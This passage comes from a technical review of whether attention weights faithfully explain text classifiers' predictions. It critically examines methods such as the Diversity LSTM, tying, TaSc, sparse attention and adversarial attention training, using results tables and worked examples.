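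They compared the attention order only with a random order, so the experiment doesn't address Serrano and Smith's strongest evidence against attention, which was that removal in gradient order often changed the decision in fewer steps. The experiment shows that the modified models' decisions depend on fewer hidden states and that attention ranks these states highly, but a better ranking might still exist.

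Shuffling the attention weights also changed the modified models' predictions substantially, while the base model's predictions barely changed on several datasets. For the Diversity LSTM, the penalty partly explains this. The average summary vector over all shuffles is h̄, which is also the summary vector under uniform attention. The penalty makes h̄ short compared with the individual hidden states, so shuffling the weights tends to cancel the evidence and move the logit towards the constant b, regardless of the text.

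### Where the attention goes

The other experiments used only the Diversity LSTM. In one of them, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to extract a rationale, a small set of words from which the classifier could still make its prediction. The network received the reward

R = p_model(y | Z) − α‖Z‖

where y is the correct class, Z is the rationale, ‖Z‖ is its length, and α sets the cost of length. Accuracy on the rationales alone was within 5% of accuracy on the full texts. They then measured how much attention the classifier gave to the rationale when it processed the whole text.

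They also correlated attention with gradients, using Pearson's r instead of Kendall's τ. Each cell below gives the base model first and the Diversity LSTM second.

| Dataset | Rationale's share of the text | Rationale's share of the attention | Attention and gradients, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.240 / 0.175 | 0.348 / 0.624 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.217 / 0.169 | 0.472 / 0.761 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
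| Yelp | 0.173 / 0.160 | 0.438 / 0.574 | 0.55 / 0.79 |
| Amazon | 0.162 / 0.240 | 0.346 / 0.396 | 0.43 / 0.77 |
| Anemia | 0.192 / 0.237 | 0.611 / 0.739 | 0.63 / 0.72 |
| Diabetes | 0.458 / 0.354 | 0.742 / 0.825 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.215 / 0.173 | 0.627 / 0.884 | 0.72 / 0.96 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.225 / 0.306 | 0.284 / 0.764 | 0.65 / 0.80 |

Rationales received more attention in the Diversity LSTM than in the base model on all eight datasets, with an average relative increase of 53.5%. However, they also became longer on Amazon, Anemia and the tweets, and a longer rationale would get more attention even if the weights were uniform. Dividing the rationale's share of attention by its share of the text corrects for this. On SST, this ratio rose from 1.5 to 3.6. On Anemia it hardly changed, and on Amazon it fell from 2.1 to about 1.7, so the Amazon result isn't really an improvement.

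The correlation with gradients also rose on all eight classification datasets, by about 30% on average. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of 64.8% over all their tasks, but more than half of that comes from Quora (0.19 to 0.58) and the two-fact bAbI task (0.16 to 0.70), where the correlation started very low. On SNLI, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The tweets gave a mixed result because the correlation rose, but so did the Jensen-Shannon divergence between attention and gradients, from 0.08 to 0.12.

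Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients. This is a good objection for a developer who only wants to know which words mattered. The comparison still helps researchers find out what a hidden state represents, because the gradient relates to the word, while the attention weight relates to the state.

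The Diversity LSTM also assigned less attention to punctuation, whose share fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp, from 23.0% to 3.4% on Quora and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon. On Amazon, punctuation still received slightly more attention than it would with uniform weights. Adjectives received about 49% more attention on average across the four sentiment datasets.

Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models on 200 texts from each of four datasets. Three people judged each text, and the majority vote decided the result. They could skip a text if they had no clear preference. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews, 62.2% of the SNLI pairs, 88.4% of the Quora pairs and 99.0% of the one-fact bAbI stories. On Yelp, they favoured it more often for highlighting only important words (89.5%) than for highlighting all the necessary ones (64.9%).

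The judges saw the texts, predictions and heatmaps but could not know what either model had computed, so their preferences measure plausibility. On SNLI, they preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps even though its attention agreed less with gradients.

### States that differ but represent the wrong words

The conicity formula uses only the hidden states, not the words, so reassigning a text's hidden states to different positions would leave conicity unchanged. The tying penalty would change, because it compares each hidden state with the embedding at the same position.

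Suppose a left-to-right network has learned to output each word one position late. In "a waste of time", suppose the word embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the hidden state at "a" is another vector, perpendicular to these, that marks the start of the text. The classifier's logit is −3 for the embedding of "waste" and 0 for the other vectors.

| Word | What its hidden state contains | Attention weight | Token-level logit |
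|---|---|---|---|
| a | start marker | 0.1 | 0 |
| waste | "a" | 0.1 | 0 |
| of | "waste" | 0.7 | −3 |
| time | "of" | 0.1 | 0 |

The hidden states are mutually perpendicular, so they satisfy the Orthogonal LSTM's constraint. Their conicity is 0.5, as it would be if every state contained its own word. The final logit is −2.1, and the probability of "positive" is 0.11. Removing the state with the most attention raises the probability to 0.5, and swapping the weights of "of" and "time" raises it to 0.43. The model therefore passes both the erasure test and the permutation test, even though its heatmap highlights "of" as the reason for the prediction.

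Tying would penalise this arrangement heavily. The squared distance between a state and its word's embedding is 2 at every position, and it would be 0 if each state contained its own word.

Gradients would also expose the problem, because changing "waste" would alter the heavily weighted state at "of". The correlation between attention and gradients is therefore the most relevant of Mohankumar and colleagues' results for whether hidden states represent their own words. It rose on every classification dataset, so their trained models probably don't shift much information between positions. This is likely because each word's embedding enters the network at its own position, which makes it the easiest source of differences between neighbouring states. But no term in the Diversity LSTM's loss requires hidden states to represent their own words.

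Tying and conicity penalties also treat repeated words differently. In "brilliant, brilliant film", tying gives both occurrences of "brilliant" the same target, while a conicity penalty increases the loss when hidden states resemble their average, even if the words are the same. Tying also allows similar hidden states for different words with similar embeddings, as "terrible" and "awful" may have. Unlike tying, a conicity penalty works when hidden states and embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

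### Agreement between saliency methods

In 2022, Jukić and colleagues applied both penalties to the same models to test their suspicion that saliency methods disagree because hidden states mix words together. They left out the Orthogonal LSTM because they considered the conicity penalty more efficient and stable.

They used a BiLSTM with additive attention and the transformer DistilBERT. The datasets included SST, IMDB, SUBJ and TREC. In SUBJ, the model decides whether a snippet about a film is subjective or objective, and in TREC, it decides whether a question asks about a person or another kind of entity. The saliency methods were DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. They omitted LIME because it required too much computation to run on every test text.

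The table shows agreement averaged over all six pairs of methods and five training runs, for the base model, the conicity penalty and tying, in that order. It gives both Kendall's τ and Pearson's r, which Jukić and colleagues prefer.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, r | BiLSTM, τ | DistilBERT, r | DistilBERT, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.66 / 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.28 / 0.36 |
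| SST | 0.65 / 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.33 |
| TREC | 0.52 / 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.37 / 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.28 |
| IMDB | 0.72 / 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.47 / 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.24 |

In the BiLSTM, tying raised agreement on every dataset by both measures. The conicity penalty had a larger effect than tying on TREC, where r rose from 0.52 to 0.98, but it was less reliable: on IMDB it lowered r while raising τ, and on SUBJ it did the reverse, so whether it helped depends on which correlation is used. The BiLSTM averages also somewhat overstate agreement, because DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP agreed perfectly in the base model on every dataset. Without that pair, the average τ on IMDB would be 0.36 instead of 0.47.

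Tying lowered the BiLSTM's test F1 most on SUBJ and IMDB, by 3 points each, while the conicity penalty lowered it by 1 to 3 points on every dataset.

In DistilBERT, tying raised agreement on every dataset, but the conicity penalty made almost no difference on SST or TREC, perhaps because it was weak there. Jukić and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points of validation F1, which led them to a penalty strength of 0.1 on both datasets, the lowest they tried. On SUBJ they used a strength of 5, and r rose from 0.31 to 0.48. These results show that tying allowed a larger gain in agreement for a similar loss of performance, but they don't show that conicity is irrelevant in transformers.

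### Easy and difficult texts

Jukić and colleagues tested whether saliency methods agree most on texts that a model classifies easily. They tracked each text over five passes through the training data and called it easy if the model classified it correctly every time, hard if it never did, and ambiguous if it did two or three times. The table gives r without a penalty and then with tying.

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
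|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.74 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.51 |

Agreement was highest on ambiguous texts, both with and without tying. Jukić and colleagues don't name the model behind these figures, but the values are close to DistilBERT's overall averages and far below the BiLSTM's, so the same pattern may not hold in recurrent networks.

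They attribute this to easy texts containing many pieces of evidence for the same answer. Small changes to the input then have little effect on the model's representation of the text, which gives gradient-based methods very little information. In an ambiguous text, a small change can have a large effect, so these methods can identify the important words more precisely. In support of this, they found that the representation's sensitivity to the input had a correlation of −0.39 with the model's confidence without a penalty, and almost no correlation with tying. The result also fits Tutek and Šnajder's suspicion that information from other words takes over a hidden state mainly when the model is confident.

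### What higher agreement implies

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong if they compare the text with different reference inputs or measure different quantities, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Jukić and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that at least one method is unfaithful, but some of the low agreement in the base models may have been harmless, in which case raising it didn't correct an error.

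Agreement can also rise because the model has become simpler. If tying made every hidden state equal to its embedding and the attention weights were held fixed, each word would contribute α_t (w · e_t) to the final logit, independently of the other words. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would both return exactly this value if the reference were a text of all-zero embeddings. They can differ only when words interact or the attention weights change with the input. As tying moves a model towards this extreme, the methods should agree more, and one score per word becomes a more accurate description of the model. This helps someone who needs an explanation of the newly trained model, but it does not make explanations of the original model more faithful.

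*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, but acknowledges that agreement doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable. The practical benefit of agreement is that the choice of method matters less. Several methods can also make the same mistake, and Jukić and colleagues say they cannot verify their assumption that most methods are close to the truth.

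Attention was not one of their four methods. Their results apply to attention heatmaps only if the mixing of words in hidden states causes both problems, as they believe. They found gains from tying in the BiLSTM, which is consistent with that belief, but didn't measure whether attention agreed better with the saliency methods after tying.

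## Methods that change the attention weights instead of the hidden states

Tying and the conicity penalty change the hidden states and let the attention component adapt. Several other methods change only how the model weights the hidden states, which can make each state's contribution to a prediction clearer. But if the state at "of" contains the evidence from "waste", a larger or clearer weight on that state still highlights the wrong word. A method that acts on the weights therefore corrects the heatmap only if it also encourages the network to keep each word's evidence at its own position.

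### Scaling attention with a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, accept Tutek and Šnajder's point that an attention weight refers to a word in context. Their remedy, Task-Scaling (TaSc), adds a score γ_t that depends only on the word and is the same in every text. The summary vector becomes

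s = Σ_t γ_t α_t h_t

In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one number β for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies it by the sum of the entries of the word's embedding:

γ_t = β_t Σ_j e_{t,j}

A second version, Feat-TaSc, learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding, and a third, Conv-TaSc, passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network.

In the leaky version of "what a waste", the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the values of w · h_t are −2.5, −2.8 and −3. Erasing the state at "waste" barely changed that prediction. If the model learns a score of 1.5 for "waste" and 0.1 for "what" and "a", the logit is −3.23, nearly all of it from the position of "waste", and erasing that state raises the probability of "positive" from 0.04 to 0.43. The states at "what" and "a" still contain evidence from "waste", but their low scores keep most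 of it from reaching the classifier.

This is a useful workaround for leakage into neutral words, but it doesn't fix the hidden states. The state at "waste" can still contain evidence from anywhere in the text. The loss also doesn't require the model to use the scores this way, and if every score is 1, the result is the base model.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested bidirectional LSTMs and GRUs, a convolutional encoder, a per-word encoder and BERT, a large pretrained transformer. Their datasets were SST, IMDB, AG News, Anemia and the drug reaction tweets. With Lin-TaSc, the F1 scores of the LSTMs and GRUs never fell by more than 0.02, and on SST they rose slightly.

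In their erasure tests, Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text and reran the whole model. This is stricter in one respect than Serrano and Smith's tests, which set attention weights to zero, because it tests the words themselves. They measured how often deleting the top-ranked word changed the decision, and what share of the words they had to delete before it changed. The table gives averages over all encoders and datasets, first without TaSc and then with Lin-TaSc. The gradient is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the attention weight.

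| Words ranked by | Top word changes decision, additive | Top word changes decision, dot-product | Share deleted, additive | Share deleted, dot-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.4% / 7.3% | 5.4% / 4.3% | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Gradient | 8.2% / 10.2% | 6.9% / 10.9% | 0.36 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.22 |
| Attention × gradient | 11.7% / 14.0% | 8.2% / 11.8% | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.21 |

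For the GRU, ranking by the product reduced the share of words deleted from 0.43 to 0.16. For the LSTM, the share with Lin-TaSc averaged about 0.20 over the five datasets, ranging from 0.01 on Anemia to around 0.4 on AG News. Chrysostomou and Aletras published the LSTM's starting value only in a plot, but they say that both recurrent encoders became comparable to the convolutional and per-word ones. On Anemia, the average number of words deleted over all encoders fell from 220 to 44.

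The ordinary attention heatmap gained much less from TaSc, and deleting the word with the most attention changed the decision less often with TaSc than without it. This is because the heatmap shows only α_t, while TaSc weights each state by γ_t α_t, so the heatmap omits γ_t. The derivative of the logit with respect to α_t is γ_t (w · h_t), and multiplying it by α_t gives exactly what position t adds to the logit. The TaSc results therefore support using this product as an explanation more than they support using the ordinary heatmap.

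Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the product with word deletion, Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the input by its gradient. The product needed fewer deletions to change the model's decision in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they calculated the product on models with TaSc and the other scores on models without TaSc. The other methods also needed fewer deletions in most cases once the model had TaSc, so some of the gain must come from TaSc making decisions easier to change, whichever method ranks the words.

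The learned numbers β have limits as an explanation by themselves. In an LSTM trained on IMDB, the largest ones went to words such as "excellent", "perfect" and "waste", but their signs did not match the classes. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute this mismatch to complex nonlinear relationships in the model. Part of the reason may also be that Lin-TaSc multiplies β by the sum of the embedding's entries, which can be positive or negative for reasons unrelated to the task.

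### Concentrating attention on fewer states

A heatmap that spreads its weight over 200 words is hard to use, so several researchers have tried to make attention sparse. One way is to add the entropy of the weights to the training loss:

H(α) = −Σ_t α_t ln α_t

Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one word has all the attention. Nguyen and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, ln T for a text of T words, so that it runs from 0 to 1. For the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 0.73.

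Liu, Chuang and Lee (2016), in *Attention-based Memory Selection Recurrent Network for Language Modeling*, applied an early version of the penalty to an LSTM that predicts the next word. Perplexity, which is lower for a better model, fell from 133.4 to 131.4 on Penn Treebank, but rose from 92.5 to 99.8 on telephone conversations and from 86.9 to 88.3 on Chinese news. They concluded that the assumption behind the penalty, that only a few earlier positions are relevant, is probably not very accurate.

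The alternative is to replace the softmax. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax instead returns the set of weights p closest to the attention scores z:

sparsemax(z) = argmin_p ‖p − z‖²

where the entries of p must be non-negative and sum to 1. In practice, this means subtracting the same threshold from every score and setting negative results to zero. For the scores 0, 0.69 and 1.95 in "what a waste", the threshold is 0.95 and the weights are 0, 0 and 1. If the score of "a" were 1.55, the threshold would be 1.25 and the weights would be 0, 0.3 and 0.7. A variant called sparsegen has a setting λ, below 1, that controls the sparsity. In its basic form it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so λ = 0.5 doubles them.

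Treviso and Martins (2020) argue for this approach in *The Explanation Game*. They treat the words with non-zero attention as the explanation, which they say should be more faithful because the mechanism that selects the words also affects the decision. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a sparse alternative, barely changed the accuracy of their recurrent classifiers, which went from 86.2% to 86.3% on SST and from 91.8% to 91.5% on IMDB. To evaluate explanations, they gave the selected words, without their order, to a linear classifier and checked whether it could predict the original model's output. Attention-based explanations did better on this test than gradients or erasure.

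The test has the advantage of using words instead of hidden states. But a list containing "terrible" lets the second classifier predict "negative" even if the original model depended on "awful". Treviso and Martins themselves treat successful communication as a criterion of plausibility.

### Few states, many words

A word whose own hidden state gets no attention can still affect the prediction through other states. For example, an older kind of recurrent model has no attention component and passes only the last hidden state to the next stage. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that this is equivalent to giving the last state a weight of 1 and all the others 0. These weights are as sparse as possible, but the model can still use earlier words through the last state.

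Meister and colleagues measured how many words influence each hidden state. They took the gradient of the state's norm with respect to each word's embedding, scaled the gradient sizes to sum to 1, and calculated their normalised entropy. The entropy ranges from 0, when one word has all the influence, to 1, when every word has the same influence. They also calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and gradient-based importance, separately for the input words and the hidden states. Each table cell gives the result for a BiLSTM with softmax, then with sparsemax.

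| Dataset | Entropy of words' influence on a state | τ, attention and words | τ, attention and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.98 |
| SST | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.97 |

For a review of 179 words, an entropy of 0.72 is equivalent to about 42 words influencing the state equally and the rest having no influence. Attention that selects one hidden state can therefore still draw on many words. With sparsemax, attention ranked the hidden states almost perfectly by their influence on the summary vector, but the correlation at the word level remained at 0.45 or below. Some of the near-perfect ranking follows from how the summary vector is calculated, because a state with no attention has no influence on it.

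Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may encourage the network to mix information between words more. This is plausible because, if the evidence is spread over eight positions and only two receive attention, the LSTM can use all of it only by moving it to those two. But the entropy figures hardly changed, and fell on two of the three datasets, so they don't confirm that mixing increased.

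The claim that sparsity makes attention less faithful also depends on the dataset. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as Meister and colleagues increased the sparsity, but on SST, switching to sparsemax raised it from 0.25 to 0.45. They also write that word importance became more spread out as sparsity increased, but their published correlations between λ and the entropy of word importance are negative (−0.94 for the BiLSTM on IMDB). Since a larger λ means sparser attention, this implies that importance became more concentrated. The text contradicts the published correlations, so this result shouldn't count as evidence for either side. Their safer conclusion is that sparse attention identifies influential hidden states without identifying a small set of influential words.

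*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* summarises the study by Meister and colleagues as finding that sparsity decreases plausibility. This is misleading in the sense of plausibility used here, because they didn't test whether people found the heatmaps convincing. Nguyen and colleagues did compare attention with words that human annotators had highlighted, in BiLSTMs trained on restaurant reviews, hate-speech detection and pairs of sentences. The entropy penalty improved the match marginally. When it was too strong, the attention for one sentence pair fell on a single word in each sentence, "with" and "rug". Over the whole dataset, a penalty of that strength lowered the F-score only from 0.815 to about 0.793. The word "with" is almost no help in judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the states that received attention presumably contained a lot of information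 from other words.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained models with three and five BiLSTM layers. Extra layers made plausible attention harder to obtain, even when the researchers trained the weights directly on the human highlights, and depth mattered more than the choice of method. They suspect that the encoder keeps the information that helps classification and suppresses what the attention component needs to tell words apart. If so, the problem arises in the hidden states, before the weights are computed, and a penalty on the weights would not correct it.

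Sparsity does address a different fault, where an accurate model's attention favours the wrong part of the input. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) found this with inputs assembled from several parts. In most of these cases the weights were spread out, which is a reason to penalise entropy.

Research on sparse attention has since moved to transformers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that sparsifying a trained model's attention concentrates the relevant computation in a small number of attention heads and connections, while keeping the training loss at its original level. It also warns against treating these simpler circuits as complete explanations of the model's behaviour. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the method's main limitation.

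### Training against disturbed attention

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, treat the ease of manipulating attention as a lack of robustness. They adapted adversarial training, in which a model practises on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Here the alteration applies to the attention scores before the softmax. If u is the vector of scores, the disturbance is

r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇_u L

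so it has length ε and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus the loss with scores u + r.

In "what a waste", the three words have w · h_t values of −0.2, 0.1 and −3 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A disturbance with ε = 1 changes the weights to about 0.16, 0.44 and 0.40, which raises the probability of "positive" from 0.11 to 0.23. Training then pushes that probability back down.

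A second version, Attention iAT, builds the disturbance from the differences between each word's score and the other words' scores. It rescales these differences to a fixed length, so they matter even when the scores are nearly equal. The experiments used a single-layer BiLSTM with additive attention. The table gives F1 in percent and Pearson's r between attention and gradients with respect to the words.

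| Dataset | Base: F1 / r | Random noise in the scores: F1 / r | Adversarial: F1 / r | Attention iAT: F1 / r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.3 / 0.65 | 81.9 / 0.53 | 81.7 / 0.85 | 82.2 / 0.88 |
| IMDB | 88.8 / 0.79 | 89.8 / 0.63 | 90.0 / 0.82 | 90.2 / 0.86 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.1 / 0.89 | 96.1 / 0.88 | 96.7 / 0.87 | 96.6 / 0.90 |
| AG News | 95.3 / 0.82 | 96.1 / 0.79 | 96.1 / 0.84 | 96.2 / 0.89 |

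Random noise accounts for most of the gain in F1 and in accuracy on the bAbI questions that need two facts, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 80.6% with noise and to 85.4% with Attention iAT. Only the adversarial methods increased agreement with gradients, since noise lowered it (r) on all four classification datasets. Kitada and Iyatomi suggest that noise smooths out the gradients.

A model can learn to withstand these disturbances in two ways, with opposite effects on a heatmap. It can move the attention scores so far apart that a disturbance of length ε barely changes the weights, or it can make all the token-level logits nearly equal, as in the leaky version of "what a waste". Both solutions lower the training loss, but tying discourages the second.

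The heatmaps Kitada and Iyatomi show became more concentrated, which fits the first solution. The correlation with gradients is also encouraging, because these gradients concern the words and not just the hidden states. But sharper attention can raise Pearson's r without ranking the less important words any better. Kitada and Iyatomi didn't delete words or replace the learned weights after training, and either test would have helped distinguish the two solutions. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), a thesis, extends the method to virtual adversarial training, a related technique that can also use unlabelled texts.

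### A penalty on distant attention

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, a preprint, makes a stronger claim for training the attention pattern itself. He fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a transformer language model with 12 layers, on a single book. An algorithm divides each text into blocks of related words, and the training loss includes the penalty

Σ λ(ℓ) A_ij d(i, j)

where A_ij is the attention from word i to word j in one attention head of layer ℓ, d(i, j) is the distance between their blocks, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and pairs of words. In the version he recommends, λ(ℓ) = (ℓ/11)⁵ for layers numbered 0 to 11, so the penalty is negligible in the early layers and strong only in the last few. This raised perplexity from 7.57 to 7.87.

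Diederich argues that "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism" because the trained attention is the mechanism by which the model processes information. But attention weights contribute directly to the computation in every attention model, including the BiLSTMs that Jain and Wallace criticised, so if that were enough to make them faithful, no penalty would be necessary. The gap is between a word and the vector that represents it, because the vector can also contain information from other words. This method still lets the early layers mix information from different words before the penalty takes effect.

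The penalty also changed the attention very little in the recommended model. The average entropy was 2.43 bits with the penalty and 2.42 without it. The share of attention that followed the block structure rose from 0.119 to 0.194, far below the 0.509 reached with the full penalty in every layer. In his example sentence, that share was 0.62 in the first layer, which has no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, where the penalty is strongest. In the last layer, 58.4% of the attention from the final full stop went to "The neural network", the most distant block in the sentence.

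Diederich concludes from that figure that the model bases its decision mainly on the neural network. This is the usual inference from a heatmap, but the vector here has already passed through 11 layers of mixing. He didn't test the inference by removing the phrase and checking whether the prediction changed. He acknowledges that his metrics don't establish interpretability and proposes asking experts whether the patterns reveal meaningful reasoning, which would measure plausibility.

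## Whether greater fragility shows greater faithfulness

In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder concluded that tying and the MLM regulariser make attention a more faithful explanation. Their case depends largely on fragility, which is how much predictions change when someone replaces the learned attention weights after training:

1. If an attention weight faithfully explains a prediction, changing the weight should change the prediction.
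2. Replacing the weights usually changes the predictions of regularised models more than those of base models.
3. So attention is more faithful in regularised models.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Everyone with measles has a fever, but a fever doesn't show that someone has measles.

In a stronger version of the argument, Tutek and Šnajder hold that fragility supports interpretability because it indicates that fewer explanations are compatible with the model's decision. If a model makes the same prediction for a review whether its attention falls on "waste", "was" or "of", the learned heatmap is one of many that would produce that prediction. In a fragile model, most of the alternatives would change the prediction.

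In regularised models, each hidden state also retains more information about the word at its position, and the average word by itself hardly favours either class. If the states identify their words, neutral words provide little evidence, and the prediction depends on where the attention goes, then it is natural to infer that attention picks out the words that provide the evidence.

This inference is reasonable, and much better than one from fragility alone, but it has gaps. Tutek and Šnajder were aware of at least one, since they write after the fragility results that they still need to determine whether a high weight on a hidden state faithfully measures the importance of the corresponding input.

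### Whether faithful attention must be fragile

When every word in a review supports the same verdict, the model's prediction can stay the same whatever the attention weights, even without leakage. Repetition in longer texts has the same effect.

In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict which laws apply to a court case. The classifier uses Sentence-BERT, a transformer, to turn each sentence of the case into a vector separately. For each law, it then takes an attention-weighted average of these vectors. No information passes between sentences before the attention step, so each vector represents only its own sentence.

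For every law the model predicted, they removed the sentences with the most attention and ran the model again. Because the model processes each sentence separately, removing them is the same as setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. They also tested whether the highlighted sentences alone were enough to produce the same prediction.

| Cases | Prediction lost without the highlighted sentences | Prediction kept with only the highlighted sentences |
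|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 possible laws | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 possible articles | 12.2% | 90.2% |

In the European cases, nearly 88% of predictions stayed the same when the sentences that supposedly explained them were removed. Pawar and colleagues think this is probably because the case descriptions are long and repetitive. If so, the removed sentences may well have been real reasons for the predictions, with other sentences repeating the same reasons. The results would be easier to interpret if Pawar and colleagues had also removed sentences at random. There are only ten articles to predict, so many predictions might also stay the same after random removal.

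Robust predictions are weak evidence that attention is unfaithful in repetitive texts. Fragility is a fair requirement when a text contains a few decisive words and a lot of filler, as many film reviews do. Comparing a base model with a tied one on the same reviews also helps, because the amount of repetition is the same for both.

### What a large drop in performance can mean

On Diabetes, every replacement of the weights reduced F1 to 0 in both the base model and the regularised ones. If fragility measured faithfulness, no penalty could make the base model's attention more faithful on this dataset.

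An F1 of 0 can also mean that the model assigns every text to the negative class. The zeros on Diabetes, and the tied model's zero on Anemia with dot-product attention, are compatible with faithful attention, but they may show little more than which class the model defaults to.

Another problem is that the gradient each hidden state receives from the task loss scales with its attention, so training does little to shape the logits of states with almost no attention. Uniform or shuffled weights move attention to those states, so the new prediction depends on logits that barely affected the loss during training.

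Erasure tests have a similar problem. Bastings and Filippova note that the probability may fall only because the altered text is unlike the training data.

Fragility is also weak evidence that the weights rank the important words correctly. Suppose a 200-word review has two decisive words with token-level logits of 4 and 2, and every other word has a logit of 0. One model gives the two words attention weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The final logits are 3.0 and 2.4, so both models confidently classify the review as positive. With uniform weights, both logits fall to 0.03. The models are almost equally fragile, even though their weights rank the two words in opposite orders.

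Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that longer texts are also more fragile whatever the training method. Replacing attention does more damage on IMDB, where texts are longer, than on SST, but this does not show that attention is more faithful on IMDB.

### Moving attention in a chosen direction

Shuffling tests whether predictions change at all. A more informative experiment would move attention in a particular direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

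In the preprint *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried this with transformer language models. They had hypothesised that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model retain earlier context. To test whether attention to these tokens was responsible, they added a constant to the tokens' attention scores in every layer and head. If attention was responsible, the models should have made better use of context.

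With a constant of 2, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16–24%. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at some short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive.

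This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The shift was also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so a rise of 16–24% would be expected only if function tokens already had roughly 80% of the attention. Otherwise, the measurement may have missed much of the change.

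Their other main argument is that the rate at which attention declines with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. This argument has a more basic problem, because the comparison of two models that they treat as their best evidence suggests the opposite. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 90% in the smaller LLaMA model and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA in 58.5%. The model that kept more of its attention therefore also retrieved more facts, as one would expect if the decline did matter.

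Dangal and Shakya's experiment is still a useful model for testing recurrent classifiers, because they predicted the direction of the effect and checked that attention had moved before interpreting the results. In a sentiment classifier, the equivalent test would raise the attention weight on "of" in a negative review. If the hidden state at "of" represents that word, the prediction should become less confident. If it contains evidence from "waste", the prediction could stay the same or become more negative. Shuffling the attention weights does not separate these cases.

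### What a weight leaves out

Position t contributes α_t ℓ_t to the final logit, where α_t is the attention weight and ℓ_t is the token-level logit. A heatmap of the weights leaves out ℓ_t, so it doesn't show the direction of the contribution or much of its size.

Take the sentence "a brilliant cast in a dull film", with these invented values:

| Word | Attention weight | Token-level logit | Contribution |
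|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| dull | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| all other words | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The final logit is −0.7 and the probability of "positive" is 0.33, so the model classifies the sentence as negative. The heatmap highlights "brilliant", which counted against that decision. The prediction is fragile, because moving all the attention to "brilliant" would raise the probability of "positive" to 0.73. Someone who saw only the heatmap would get the wrong explanation, even though the attention weights affect the prediction, and even if each hidden state represented its own word perfectly.

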